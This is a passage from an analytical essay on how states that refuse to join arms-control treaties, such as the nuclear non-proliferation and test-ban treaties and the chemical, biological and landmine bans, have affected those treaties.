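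Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, made a similar argument about treaty compliance. Other scholars had noticed that states usually comply with treaties even when nobody punishes violations, and had concluded that punishment matters little. Downs and colleagues compared this with judging school orchestras by their mistakes. An orchestra that has stopped rehearsing may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier music. States likewise tend to choose treaties they can keep. Depth should therefore mean how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

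By that standard, several well-known treaties were shallow. A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers at about its existing level. Its successor, SALT II, would have let the two countries increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before the Montreal Protocol was ratified. Deeper agreements give states more to gain by cheating. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s was unusually ambitious, and its members broke it repeatedly. Japan's cruiser *Atago*, for example, was 20% larger than announced.

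One possible exception to the rule is the START agreement, which cut long-range nuclear warheads by about 40% with no provision for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. They may be right, but their reply shows how hard it is to measure depth, since nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty.

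### Holdouts that are not free riding

Some holdouts have other reasons for refusing, and the remedies that work on free riders may fail with them.

A state that fears attack may want a weapon's protection more than its neighbours' restraint. Like Armenia with the mine ban, it may join only if particular neighbours do, no matter how many distant states have joined. A developer that fears losing a race to build powerful AI may reason the same way. Others refuse because they consider the rule unfair.

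Some holdouts don't believe in the danger. In the model, such an actor puts no value on anyone's safety effort, so it loses nothing if its refusal triggers a minimum participation clause and the agreement fails. Payments, penalties or evidence of the danger could still persuade it to join, although members may have to wait for an accident to provide that evidence.

Several reasons can also apply at once. Hockey players told *Newsweek* that they didn't wear helmets because of vanity, fear of ridicule and a belief that helmets would make them play worse. Don Awrey, who had seen Green's injury, said he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that television viewers in Boston could see he still didn't.

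## What have holdouts done to nuclear arms control?

India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly because each feared a neighbour and wanted nuclear weapons, which the treaty would have barred them from acquiring. India also objected that the treaty discriminated in favour of the five recognised nuclear powers. North Korea joined in 1985, secretly worked on nuclear weapons while still a member, and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving.

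The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) used to have many more holdouts. Williams and Wolfsthal (2005), in *The NPT at 35*, count 64 members when it took effect in 1970, and France and China, two of the five recognised nuclear powers, joined only in 1992. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists 191 members. That total still includes North Korea, because the members have never settled whether its withdrawal was valid.

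Supporters of the treaty have long considered universal membership vital, as Ogilvie-White and Álvarez Valdé note in an article on the three states that never joined. Those states have done real damage, but less than one would expect if universal membership were vital.

### How neighbours reacted

India and Pakistan are the clearest case of one holdout helping to produce another. India lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first nuclear weapon two years later. In 1974 India tested its own nuclear device, describing the test as peaceful. Pakistan had begun work on a bomb in 1972, after losing a war with India, and the Indian test made that work more urgent. When India tested again in May 1998, Pakistan conducted its own tests within three weeks.

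In the Middle East the link is harder to establish. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but most experts think it built its first in the late 1960s. Iraq and Libya later sought such weapons while they were members of the treaty, and Iran hid major parts of its nuclear programme for 18 years. Israel's arsenal may have encouraged all three. But Iraq and Iran fought each other for most of the 1980s, and each had enough reason to want a bomb even if Israel had none.

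Iraq, Libya and Iran have not built nuclear weapons, but the treaty is only part of the reason. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981, and Israel and the United States have since attacked nuclear sites in Iran that were open to international inspectors. A June 2026 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warns that these attacks strengthen the impression that giving up nuclear weapons brings no real security. If other treaty members come to believe this, Israel, a holdout, will have weakened the treaty while trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

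North Korea has tested nuclear weapons six times since 2006. Its neighbours South Korea and Japan are rich, have large nuclear industries and could probably build a bomb within a few years, but both remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and neither has built one. Doubts about whether the United States would defend them fuel debate there, according to the European Leadership Network's *How opposing views on nuclear deterrence fracture the non-proliferation regime*. Because the American guarantee has protected both countries throughout, nobody can say whether the treaty alone would have kept them from building a bomb.

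So far, no member has left the nuclear treaty to match a neighbour's bomb. North Korea is the only member to have left, and it blamed American hostility. By contrast, five members left the mine ban within months of each other. Mines are cheap and an army can lay them at once, while a state that quits the nuclear treaty faces years of danger before it has a usable weapon.

### What Pakistan's bomb-maker sold

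A holdout that supplies others poses a danger beyond its own arsenal. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's effort to enrich uranium, later sold the technology abroad through a private network. Williams and Wolfsthal write that the network had contacts and front companies in more than half a dozen countries. It came to light after Libya renounced its weapons programme in December 2003 and let inspectors into its facilities.

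Khan's best-known customers were Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran began buying from him in the late 1980s and used what it learned to build its enrichment programme. Libya spent heavily but was still far from a bomb when it gave up. North Korea already had a plutonium route to a weapon, and Khan's help gave it a second route. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president at the time, later wrote that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges.

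All three countries belonged to the treaty when they began buying. A holdout's technology therefore spread through members that were breaking their promises, and some of the middlemen and workshops were in member states too. Getting Pakistan to join might have stopped the sales, but so might better policing by existing members.

It is also unclear how far Pakistan's government was responsible. Khan confessed on television in 2004 and took the blame himself, and Musharraf pardoned him. Many outside experts doubt that he could have shipped such equipment without the army's help. India and Israel are not known to have run anything comparable, but as with synthetic DNA, one willing supplier was enough.

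### The exemption for India

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied with only India's promise that it would be used peacefully. Canada suspended its nuclear trade with India. Seven supplier countries then repaired the weakness this holdout had exposed by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports.

From 1992 the group generally refused nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, though it exempted the five recognised powers. India would not open all of its facilities because some of them made weapons, so it was short of uranium and had little access to foreign reactors. In terms of coalition theory, trade was a benefit reserved for members.

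In September 2008 the group, which by then had 45 members, exempted India from the rule at the urging of the United States. India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, let inspectors into the civilian ones and continue its halt on nuclear testing. It did not have to give up its weapons or stop making material for more.

Supporters of the waiver argued that decades of restrictions had failed to bring India into the treaty, and that inspectors would now see reactors previously closed to them. They pointed out that India had not sold weapons technology to others. Critics replied that India would receive one of the main benefits of membership without accepting its main duty. They feared that other states would conclude they could get the same benefit by staying outside the treaty and waiting.

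No member has left the treaty over the waiver, so the critics' worst fear has not come true. Their argument looks stronger in Pakistan's case. The United States turned down Pakistan's request for a similar deal, but China sold it more reactors, arguing that an older agreement covered them. Pakistan also later cited India's exemption as a reason to oppose new limits on weapons material.

Penalties had already proved hard to sustain. After the 1998 tests, the United States imposed economic sanctions on India and Pakistan, then waived nearly all of them by the end of the year. That fits economists' doubts about whether members will keep up penalties that also hurt them.

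### The spread that did not happen

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the American research centre CSIS. Four countries had tested them by then. Today nine have them: the five recognised powers, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026) credits the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states.

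Technical difficulty alone kept few countries from building nuclear weapons. Williams and Wolfsthal report that 35 or 40 countries knew how to build them by 2005. By then, South Africa had given up the weapons it had built, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had given up those they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

Kennedy's warning is still a poor baseline for judging the treaty's effect, which depends on what its members would have done without it. He was arguing for a test ban at the time, and he described a possibility without estimating how likely it was. Some of the countries he had in mind might have decided against the bomb anyway because of its cost, or because an ally promised to protect them.

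The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to measure the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on the spread of nuclear weapons in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains their method. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for a correlation between NPT membership and nuclear restraint. Six of 13 such studies found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

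Fuhrmann and Lupu treated each country in each year as a separate case. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, given its circumstances, then paired cases that looked similar on this and other measures but differed in whether the country had joined. From these pairs, they estimated that the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

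If the yearly chances stayed the same for ten years, about 50% of non-members would pursue a weapon at some point, compared with about 11% of members. These figures include countries that would try to get a weapon and fail. Few countries have ever pursued or acquired one, so changing the dates of a handful of secret programmes could change the result.

The main objection is that a country's membership doesn't show whether the treaty changed its behavior. A country with no interest in nuclear weapons may join and do what it would have done anyway. Another may want the weapons but join under pressure from an ally and then be constrained by inspections. A third may join under one government and have a later government regret it. The treaty makes a difference only in the last two cases.

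Matching reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because governments hide their desire for nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS considers their study the most credible statistical answer so far, but suggests that this kind of data may be unable to settle the question.

The study compares members with non-members while India, Israel and Pakistan were outside the treaty, so the 1.14% already includes any member that sought a bomb because of a holdout. The estimate therefore suggests that members remained restrained despite the holdouts, but it does not show how much safer everyone would have been if the holdouts had joined.

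Membership alone does not guarantee restraint either. North Korea did much of the work towards its bomb while still a member of the treaty, so Williams and Wolfsthal count it as the one member that successfully evaded the treaty's controls. CSIS notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, which is true if it means tested weapons.

### France and China after the 1963 test ban

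Nuclear explosions in the open air spread radioactive fallout across borders. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. France and China refused to join, and both later tested in the atmosphere.

Fallout accumulates, so the risk is close to additive and the holdouts' share can be measured. The UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation estimates that American, Soviet and British atmospheric tests had a total yield of about 409 megatons. (One megaton is the energy released by a million tonnes of TNT.) France's tests in the Pacific between 1966 and 1974 added about 10 megatons, and China's tests between 1964 and 1980 added about 21.

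The United States and the Soviet Union exploded more than 200 megatons in 1961 and 1962 alone. At that pace, they would have needed less than four months to match everything France and China exploded in the air after the ban. They might have slowed down without a treaty, and had paused testing between 1958 and 1961. But even at a tenth of their 1961–62 pace, they would have added at least 170 megatons by the end of 1980, more than five times the two holdouts' total.

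The members could tolerate the holdouts partly because they had given up so little themselves. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) points out that members could still develop new weapons by testing underground. Most American and Soviet nuclear tests took place after 1963. The ban therefore limited fallout much more than it limited weapons development.

France stopped testing in the air under pressure from countries that lived with the fallout. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and New Zealand sent navy ships to the test area in protest. France had by then prepared to test underground in the Pacific, and in 1974 it announced that its atmospheric tests would end that year. The court ruled that France's public statements about ending the tests were legally binding.

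China's reasons for stopping are less clear. It carried out its last atmospheric test in 1980, when it too could test underground, and formally renounced atmospheric testing in 1986. Neither China nor France ever joined the 1963 treaty, but being able to test underground made it easier for both to follow its ban on atmospheric tests.

### A test ban that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, including those underground. Negotiators wrote it at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, so India was able to block the final text. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority was enough, and 158 countries voted for it. Only India, Bhutan and Libya voted against.

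This avoided India's first veto but left it with a second. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states, including India, have ratified it. All 44 had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. Several nuclear powers insisted on including India because they did not want to bind themselves while it remained free to test. The requirement was meant to bring India into the treaty, but it has helped keep the treaty out of force for 30 years.

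India is one of nine holdouts among the 44 states, and it is no longer the main obstacle, if it ever was. Eight have never ratified: the United States, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The ninth, Russia, ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying that it wanted the same position as the United States. The US refusal to ratify thus gave Russia a reason, or at least an excuse, to become a holdout too.

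Yet testing nearly stopped. The table shows the latest nuclear test that each nuclear-armed state has acknowledged, and its position on the 1996 treaty.

| State | Latest acknowledged test | Position on the 1996 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1990 (as the Soviet Union) | Signed; withdrew ratification in 2023 |
| Britain | 1991 | Ratified |
| United States | 1992 | Signed only |
| France | 1996 | Ratified |
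| China | 1996 | Signed only |
| India | 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Not signed |
| North Korea | 2017 | Not signed |
| Israel | None | Signed only |

The treaty cannot explain all of this. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had stopped testing before negotiations began in 1994. The Americans and Soviets had also learned a great deal from their earlier tests (1,030 and 715 respectively, according to Kulacki's *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests*). France and China are better evidence of the treaty's influence, because both said during the talks that they needed a few final tests, carried them out, and stopped in 1996.

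Since the treaty opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested, and none of them had signed. Signing may have restrained the others even though the treaty was not in force. But the objection to Fuhrmann and Lupu's study also applies here, because states that intended to test had good reason not to sign.

The missing ratifications do the clearest harm to verification. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that a worldwide network of monitoring stations already operates and works better than the negotiators expected. But the network may miss very small explosions, or be unable to distinguish them from earthquakes or conventional blasts, and the treaty cannot provide short-notice on-site inspections until it is in force.

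This gap has become dangerous. In 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. China denies it, and the available seismic data are inconclusive. An inspection soon after the event might have helped settle the matter, although 30 of the 51 states on the treaty's executive council would have had to approve it. The United States and China are both among the holdouts that made an inspection impossible.

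President Donald Trump said in October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing because other countries were doing so. Three days later, his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions for now, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (2025). Within days, the United States cast the only vote against a UN resolution supporting the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and President Vladimir Putin told Russian agencies to study preparations for a test, according to Global Issues' *Resumption of Nuclear-Explosive Testing* (2025).

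A year later, none of the three had openly tested. China told the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 2026 that it would honour its halt on testing. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes a US experiment with ordinary explosives intended to help detect nuclear tests hidden in underground cavities. In November the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (Associated Press, 2026). They announced no major breakthrough.

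If one of them does test, the others are likely to follow. Kulacki argues that China would gain most, since it has tested only 45 times and has more left to learn. The American threat is therefore an odd response to suspected Chinese cheating, because a general return to testing would allow China to learn far more than it could have learned from one tiny explosion.

### Pakistan and the fissile-material talks

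A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, known as fissile material. A treaty to end its production for weapons has been on the agenda of the Conference on Disarmament since the 1990s. In May 2009 the conference agreed to start negotiating. Pakistan accepted that decision but then blocked the conference from carrying it out, which a single member can do because the conference works by consensus.

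Pakistan argues that a ban on new production would leave India with a permanent lead, because India could keep the larger stock it already has. Pakistan wants the treaty to cover existing stocks as well. The 2008 waiver strengthened its case by allowing India to import uranium for its civilian reactors, which leaves more of India's own uranium available for weapons.

Pakistan did not cause the earlier delay. In 2000 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty called for a verifiable production ban within five years, but the administration of George W. Bush opposed such a ban, as Williams and Wolfsthal report. Other countries may be glad to have Pakistan take the blame for blocking talks that they do not want either.

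The countries that favour a ban could leave the conference and write a treaty elsewhere, as they did with the test ban, but they would gain less than it may seem, partly because the states willing to join have already done much of what the treaty would require. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have declared that they no longer produce fissile material for weapons. A treaty would do most to change the behaviour of states that have made no such declaration, above all India and Pakistan. India is unlikely to stop production while Pakistan continues, so in this case a single refusal cancels most of the benefit.

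### The 2026 review conference

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty usually meet every five years to review it. In May 2026, after four weeks in New York, they failed to agree on a final document. It was their third failure in a row, after 2015 and 2022.

The last major obstacle to agreement at the conference was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and complained that the text no longer included an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text to a decision, so neither side had to block it publicly.

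By then the draft had been weakened, so less would be lost if it failed. The five recognised nuclear powers had worked together to remove specific promises on disarmament, and the draft had shrunk from 13 pages to eight. A paragraph on North Korea's weapons was also gone, apparently because Russia objected. Elbahtimy, who watched the final day, found in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) that many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether the text passed.

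All these countries are members. Israel, which had joined the attacks on Iran, was involved in the dispute but had no vote at the conference. The dispute also arose within the treaty, because the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections, had found Iran in breach of its obligations. The United States and Iran would probably still have disagreed about that finding even if Israel, India and Pakistan had all been members.

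Holdouts had even less to do with the failure of the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia, a member, objected to language about the nuclear power plant it had occupied in Ukraine, which is also a member. A holdout mattered more in 2015, when the United States blocked agreement over plans for a conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. Those plans were aimed largely at the arsenal of Israel, which has not joined the treaty. If Israel had already given up its weapons and joined, the members would have had much less to argue about.

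Observers disagree about how much these failures matter. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed afterwards that the treaty's legal duties continue whether or not a conference agrees on a document. NTI compares the meetings with annual climate conferences, which can be useful even when their results are weak. Elbahtimy finds such arguments too comforting, because a treaty also depends on its members' willingness to invest in it. He argues that the treaty is losing political authority among states that have already joined, and that signatures from the remaining holdouts would not restore it.

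## What have holdouts done to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines?

Some members of the chemical weapons ban have damaged it more than its four holdouts, Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan. The members went ahead without the holdouts and finished destroying all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, in July 2023. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) calls this a great success for multilateral work.

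It helped that the countries with the largest chemical weapons stockpiles joined the ban. Dawn's *N Korea, ME states say no to C-arms ban*, a 2006 news report, gives Russia's declared stockpile as more than 40,000 tonnes and the American one as 27,000. Together they account for over nine-tenths of everything the members destroyed. The Congressional Research Service notes that both countries ratified in 1997. If either had refused, the other might well have kept its weapons too.

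South Korea's government has estimated that North Korea holds between 2,500 and 5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. If that is right, the stockpile equals 3–7% of what the treaty's members destroyed. The OPCW rightly argues that the world lives under the threat of chemical weapons as long as any country may have them, but the threat is greater for some countries than for others. It has shrunk enormously for most countries, while the treaty has not reduced North Korea's stockpile, the one that matters most to South Korea.

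The holdouts' absence also leaves members with less information, because inspectors cannot visit Egypt, Israel or North Korea. The killing of Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, hinted at what they might find there. In February 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died within the hour. The United States and South Korea blamed North Korea, which denied it. North Korea does not answer letters from the OPCW, according to the organisation's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2025).

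South Sudan told the members in 2017 that it had almost finished joining and had "no reason to sit on the fence", Arab News reported. It still has not joined, though its absence matters little.

### Egypt waits for Israel

Egypt says it will not join the chemical weapons ban until Israel joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It argues that Arab states should not give up one kind of weapon of mass destruction while Israel keeps another. Egypt used poison gas in Yemen in the 1960s, but whether it still has any is unknown.

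Israel has pointed to hostile neighbours with chemical weapons. Egypt and Israel are therefore each waiting for a step the other is unlikely to take. Israel shows no sign of giving up its nuclear weapons, and Egypt's signature on a chemical treaty would be a small reward for doing so.

In the early 1990s Egypt tried to persuade the other Arab states to stay out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Most joined anyway, even though they shared Egypt's grievance against Israel and Israel conceded nothing. By 2006 the head of the OPCW, Rogelio Pfirter, could name only Egypt, Israel, Lebanon and Syria as governments that blamed the regional conflict for their refusal to join. Dawn reports that he rejected this excuse because so many countries in war zones had signed. Lebanon joined two years later.

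Israel still has not ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, although Syria's disarmament should have made that easier by removing the largest known chemical arsenal on Israel's borders. Either the arsenal was never Israel's main reason for holding out or, as later events suggest, Israel had cause to doubt that all of it was gone.

### Syria before and after it joined

*Even if Syria Complies on Chemical Arms, Six Others Still at Large* (Global Issues, September 2013) listed seven holdouts from the chemical weapons ban: Syria, Israel, Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan, Angola and Myanmar. Three have since joined, including Syria, which did so under threat of attack.

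On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. They killed hundreds of people, more than 1,400 by the American government's count. The United States prepared to bomb Syria in response. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead, and within weeks Syria had joined the treaty banning them. Syria's foreign minister promised to stop production, admit inspectors and disclose the stockpile, according to *Syria* (McBain, 2013).

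Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries shipped them out during the civil war and destroyed most of them by the end of 2014. But Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons. International investigators found that Syrian forces dropped chlorine on towns in 2014 and 2015, and killed about 90 people with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, when Syria had supposedly given up all its sarin. The Global Public Policy Institute, a research centre in Berlin, counted 336 chemical attacks in the war up to early 2019. It blamed the government for nearly all of them and found that about nine in ten came after the attack on Ghouta.

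Syria carried out more attacks as a member than it had as a holdout, but the number of attacks is a misleading measure. Most of the later ones used chlorine, which is less deadly than sarin and which any country may own because industry and waterworks need it. No later attack killed nearly as many people as the one on Ghouta. And in 2014 the Islamic State group overran much of eastern Syria, where it might have seized nerve agent if Syria had kept its large stockpile.

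Syria gained time by joining. The threat of American bombing receded for more than three years, and the other members did not suspend Syria's vote until 2021. Membership also gave inspectors the right to ask questions, and they never accepted that Syria's declaration was complete. In December 2024, days after the Assad government fell, the OPCW's director-general told its executive council that Syria had still not declared its whole programme, according to an OPCW statement carried by the trade site Alchempro (*OPCW addresses chemical weapons concerns in Syria*, 2024).

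The inspectors were right that Assad's government had undeclared chemical weapons. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from that stock, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes this as the first such work since 2014. Syria's disarmament began when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but finishing it took a change of government.

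Russia, like Syria, has belonged to the treaty without complying with it. Britain concluded that Russian agents used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, a few months after Russia announced that it had destroyed its last declared chemical weapons. Russia denies this. Excluding attacks by the Islamic State group, members have carried out nearly all the known chemical attacks since 2013, while the four remaining holdouts are suspected of one murder. No member has left the treaty because of the attacks or the murder.

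### The secret programme inside the biological weapons ban

Eight states are outside the Biological Weapons Convention. Five are small or poor countries with no known weapons programme, and there is no public evidence that the other three (Israel, Egypt and Syria) have biological weapons today. The Soviet Union, which had helped to write the treaty, committed the worst known breach.

After the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, the Soviet Union enlarged its weapons programme instead of closing it, and hid much of the work inside an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. By the late 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments learned how large it was only when a senior scientist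 defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

Iraq, unlike the Soviet Union, was outside the Biological Weapons Convention when it filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents before the Gulf War of 1991. It had signed the convention but did not ratify it until after its defeat. It did not use these weapons. Its programme was far smaller than the Soviet one, and other governments suspected it enough to vaccinate some of their troops.

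The Soviet Union's secret cheating on the biological weapons ban probably created more danger than any country's refusal to join. The Soviet programme was larger than any outsider's, and it killed people. Because it was secret, other countries had weaker defences than they would have built against an open programme. The United States had begun giving up its own biological weapons in 1969 and believed, or at least hoped, that the Soviet Union had done the same.

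Soviet secrecy had the perverse benefit of keeping other governments in compliance with the treaty. If the Soviet Union had refused to join and built the same weapons openly, they would have come under pressure to stay out and match it. By the time its lie was exposed, the Soviet Union no longer existed and no member saw a reason to leave. An open refusal is easier to prepare for than a hidden breach, but it is also more likely to start an arms race.

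The comparison is limited because it leaves out any member that has cheated without being caught, and the convention has no inspectors who could find them. Members spent years negotiating a system of checks, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The United States still accuses Russia of running an offensive programme, which Russia still denies. The lack of any way to check compliance is a much bigger problem than the eight countries that haven't joined.

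### The mine ban without the great powers

The landmine treaty is a harder test because the holdouts included the countries with the largest stocks. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all stayed out, but 122 countries signed in December 1997. The treaty took effect in March 1999, and Global Rift reports that no multilateral arms treaty had taken effect faster.

Production of anti-personnel mines has fallen sharply. More than 50 countries once made them. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), from the campaigners' annual survey, lists 12 that still do or have not ruled it out, and classes only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea as actively producing or developing them. All 12 are holdouts. The United States, Egypt and Israel are also holdouts but are not on the list.

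Open trade in landmines between governments almost stopped in the 1990s. The United States halted its exports in 1992, five years before the treaty existed, so the decline was not entirely due to the ban. The halt lasted until the United States transferred mines to Ukraine twice in late 2024. Landmine Monitor also found Iran advertising mines for export.

The treaty's members have destroyed 55 million mines. Campaigners estimate that the five big holdouts have around 45 million, including more than 26 million held by Russia, though some of these estimates are old. The treaty has therefore removed perhaps half the world's stockpiled mines, but not those of the most heavily armed states.

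The trend in casualties is less clear. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured about 25 people a day in 1999, about nine a day in 2013, the lowest rate on record, and 19 a day in 2025. According to figures that ABC News reports, more than half of the 6,929 casualties recorded in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the ban.

The holdouts are not to blame for all of this. Many of Syria's casualties are people who returned home after the war and found explosives left by several armies and armed groups. Improvised mines, mostly the work of armed groups that no treaty binds, caused the most casualties worldwide in 2024, at 2,077. Casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines better reflect what governments have done. Landmine Monitor counted 1,540 of these in 2024, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011.

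Mine clearance has followed a similar pattern. Thirty-two members have cleared every minefield they knew of, and the number of contaminated countries fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, according to Global Rift. But a war waged by one holdout, such as Russia's in Ukraine, can outweigh that progress. Ukraine reported in February 2026 that about 132,000 square kilometres of its land might contain mines or unexploded munitions, almost 120 times the area that all the treaty's members declared safe in 2024. Surveyors usually find that most suspect land is uncontaminated, and Ukraine laid some of the mines itself, but the scale is still far beyond what the ban's clearance work was meant to handle.

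### Did the ban change the outsiders?

Adam Bower, a political scientist, argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that smaller states can write a treaty over the great powers' objections and still change what all states, including the great powers, regard as acceptable. His two main examples are the mine ban and the International Criminal Court. He looks at both what states outside a treaty do and how they explain it. A government that promises to join the mine ban some day, or insists that its mines are a special exception, has started to accept the rule even while refusing to sign, whereas the ban has not influenced a government that lays mines and sees no need to explain itself.

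The United States, a holdout from the landmine ban, last used anti-personnel mines on a large scale in 1991 and stopped making them in 1997. It became the largest donor to mine clearance, and in 2014 President Barack Obama limited its use of the mines to the Korean peninsula. President Donald Trump dropped that limit in 2020 and President Joe Biden restored it in 2022. These changes show that the ban influenced US policy, but that one election could undo that influence.

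China had stopped exporting mines by the late 1990s and has voted for the yearly United Nations resolution supporting the ban. It says it has fewer than five million mines left. Campaigners once guessed that it had 110 million, but they may have been wrong. Between mid-2018 and October 2019, the campaign's researchers could confirm new use of mines by only one government, Myanmar's.

Much of this restraint may have come from having little use for landmines. The United States spent those years fighting far from home, in wars where minefields would have got in the way of its own troops. China has not fought a major land war since 1979. An army can give up a weapon it has no use for without changing its views about that weapon, which is the objection Downs and colleagues raise against treaties in general.

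We can separate the two explanations by looking at outsiders that did have a use for mines. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India and Pakistan massed their armies on the border and both laid mines along it. India laid about two million. Russia used mines in Chechnya while the treaty was new, and it has used them on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022. The norm did not stop these holdouts from using mines when they expected a land battle. Bower's evidence supports the more modest conclusion that the ban made mines embarrassing enough for outsiders to avoid when they could easily do without them. That restraint probably spared a great many people over 25 years.

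### Five members leave

The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty in March 2025, and Finland announced two weeks later that it planned to leave too. All five cited the threat from Russia, which had not joined the treaty and was free to use the anti-personnel mines they had given up.

| State | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
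| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Five of the landmine treaty's 166 members, or 3%, have left. But all five are NATO members that share a land border with Russia, and Norway is now the only such country still in the treaty.

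Finland joined the landmine ban and has since completely reversed course. It destroyed about a million mines after joining, finishing in 2015. It is now preparing to make another million, according to Newdick (2026) in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*. Geekweek's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony* reports that Poland's army has been asking manufacturers about orders in the millions.

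Fear of Russia was only part of the explanation. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a study of the Finnish decision by Sweden's defence research agency, FOI, also points to political change in the United States and Finland, and to Finland's population and economy. But it gives most weight to what Finnish planners learned about Russian strategy and tactics from the war in Ukraine.

The exits also create problems for members that remain. Sweden and Finland plan to defend northern Europe together, but Sweden reads the treaty strictly. Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026) reports that under this reading, Swedish troops cannot plan or conduct operations alongside Finnish minefields. Finland expects its mines to be fully in service by the end of 2027. Sweden may then have to interpret the ban more loosely or accept that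 the alliance will be less useful.

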